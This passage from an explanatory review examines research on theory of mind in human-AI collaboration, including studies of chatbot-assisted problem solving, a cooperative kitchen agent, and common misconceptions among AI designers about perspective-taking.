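The data don't rule out a substantial benefit from AI for people with no measured theory of mind, although Riedl and Rosas also claim that such people got none. The estimated benefit is −0.07, with a plausible range of −0.84 to 0.70. The top of that range is close to the 0.80 gain people made on questions the chatbot couldn't solve alone.

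A better test would be to teach perspective-taking to a randomly chosen half of a group and see whether that half does better with AI. Riedl has done something similar with teams of ten AI agents, whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. Telling the agents to think about what the others might do made the group's behaviour more stable, but the same instruction might not work on people.

Riedl and Rosas also find signs that only the person adapted in these conversations, which therefore provide little evidence about teams in which both sides model each other. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, by Westby and Riedl, does not fill this gap, because the simulated 4% gain described earlier rests on data from 145 people in 29 teams of five, none of which included an AI. Real teammates might have ignored an AI's messages or found them distracting, as people did in the kitchen study.

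### Do AI researchers misunderstand theory of mind?

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, think that AI researchers, themselves included, are prone to four misconceptions:

- Theory of mind is a single module that designers can add to a system.
- Every social interaction requires it, preferably in an advanced form.
- It works the same way in everyone.
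- Current AI systems already have it.

Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow familiar routines and reason about minds only when they need to, as people do. In their example, a colleague asks you to open a window. You get up without thinking, because the room is hot and opening a window is the usual response. You start to wonder what the colleague is thinking only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window than you are.

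The kitchen agent is a good example of the first two misconceptions. It had a separate module that ran every 75 steps, whether or not the person had done anything puzzling. But a better design might not have raised the scores, since both players could see almost everything they needed.

The evidence against the third misconception is more direct, because Seow and colleagues predicted people much better after fitting their model to each individual. Gong and colleagues' results count against the fourth, at least for the older models they tested, since higher scores on story tests didn't make those models more helpful with practical tasks.

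Relying on routines is risky when a teammate may have a second-order false belief. Ana notices nothing odd until Ben fails to turn up at shelf A, and by then they have lost the payoff. Routines work well when mistakes have minor consequences and are soon noticed. When a mistake would have serious consequences, it makes sense to check what a teammate knows even if nothing seems wrong.

Van der Meulen and colleagues also want people to learn how each AI system works, because AI doesn't share the bodies and experiences that help people understand each other. By contrast, Riedl told Northeastern University that "there's no special AI skill" and that ordinary soft skills are enough. Either view could explain why people left out the question. They may not have considered the chatbot's perspective, or may not have known what a chatbot can see.

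*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) provides some evidence that it helps people to learn about the particular system they work with. It re-analyses studies in which people got advice from AI. On average, people with AI advice did no better than the better of the two alone. Studies that told people how their decisions turned out tended to have better results, especially if the AI also explained its advice. Studies that gave explanations without this feedback tended to have worse results. People may need feedback to learn when an AI is reliable, although other differences between the studies could also explain the pattern.

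*Theory of Whose Mind?* (Elmadagli and Renoux, 2026) goes further and argues that social robotics should abandon the concept of theory of mind. Designers could drop the term, but a robot in Ben's place would still need some way to predict that Ana will go to shelf A.

### Did anyone measure second-order beliefs?

None of these studies reports a separate measure of people's second-order beliefs, or of how often those beliefs are false. Seow and colleagues measured how well an agent predicted choices, Gong and colleagues measured the quality of a model's help, and Riedl and Weidmann measured perspective-taking in general. The researchers in the card-sorting study described earlier didn't check the learner's estimates of what teachers thought it knew.

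Zhang and colleagues came closest when they asked people whether the agent understood them, which is a question about the agent's model, but they compared the answers only between the two versions of the agent. Because the module wrote its conclusions in plain English, they could also have asked each person what the agent had concluded about their habits and compared the answer with the module's latest note. If someone thought the agent expected them to cook the beef, but the note recorded that they preferred to prepare bread, that person held a second-order false belief. The researchers could then have checked whether the beef burned in such cases.
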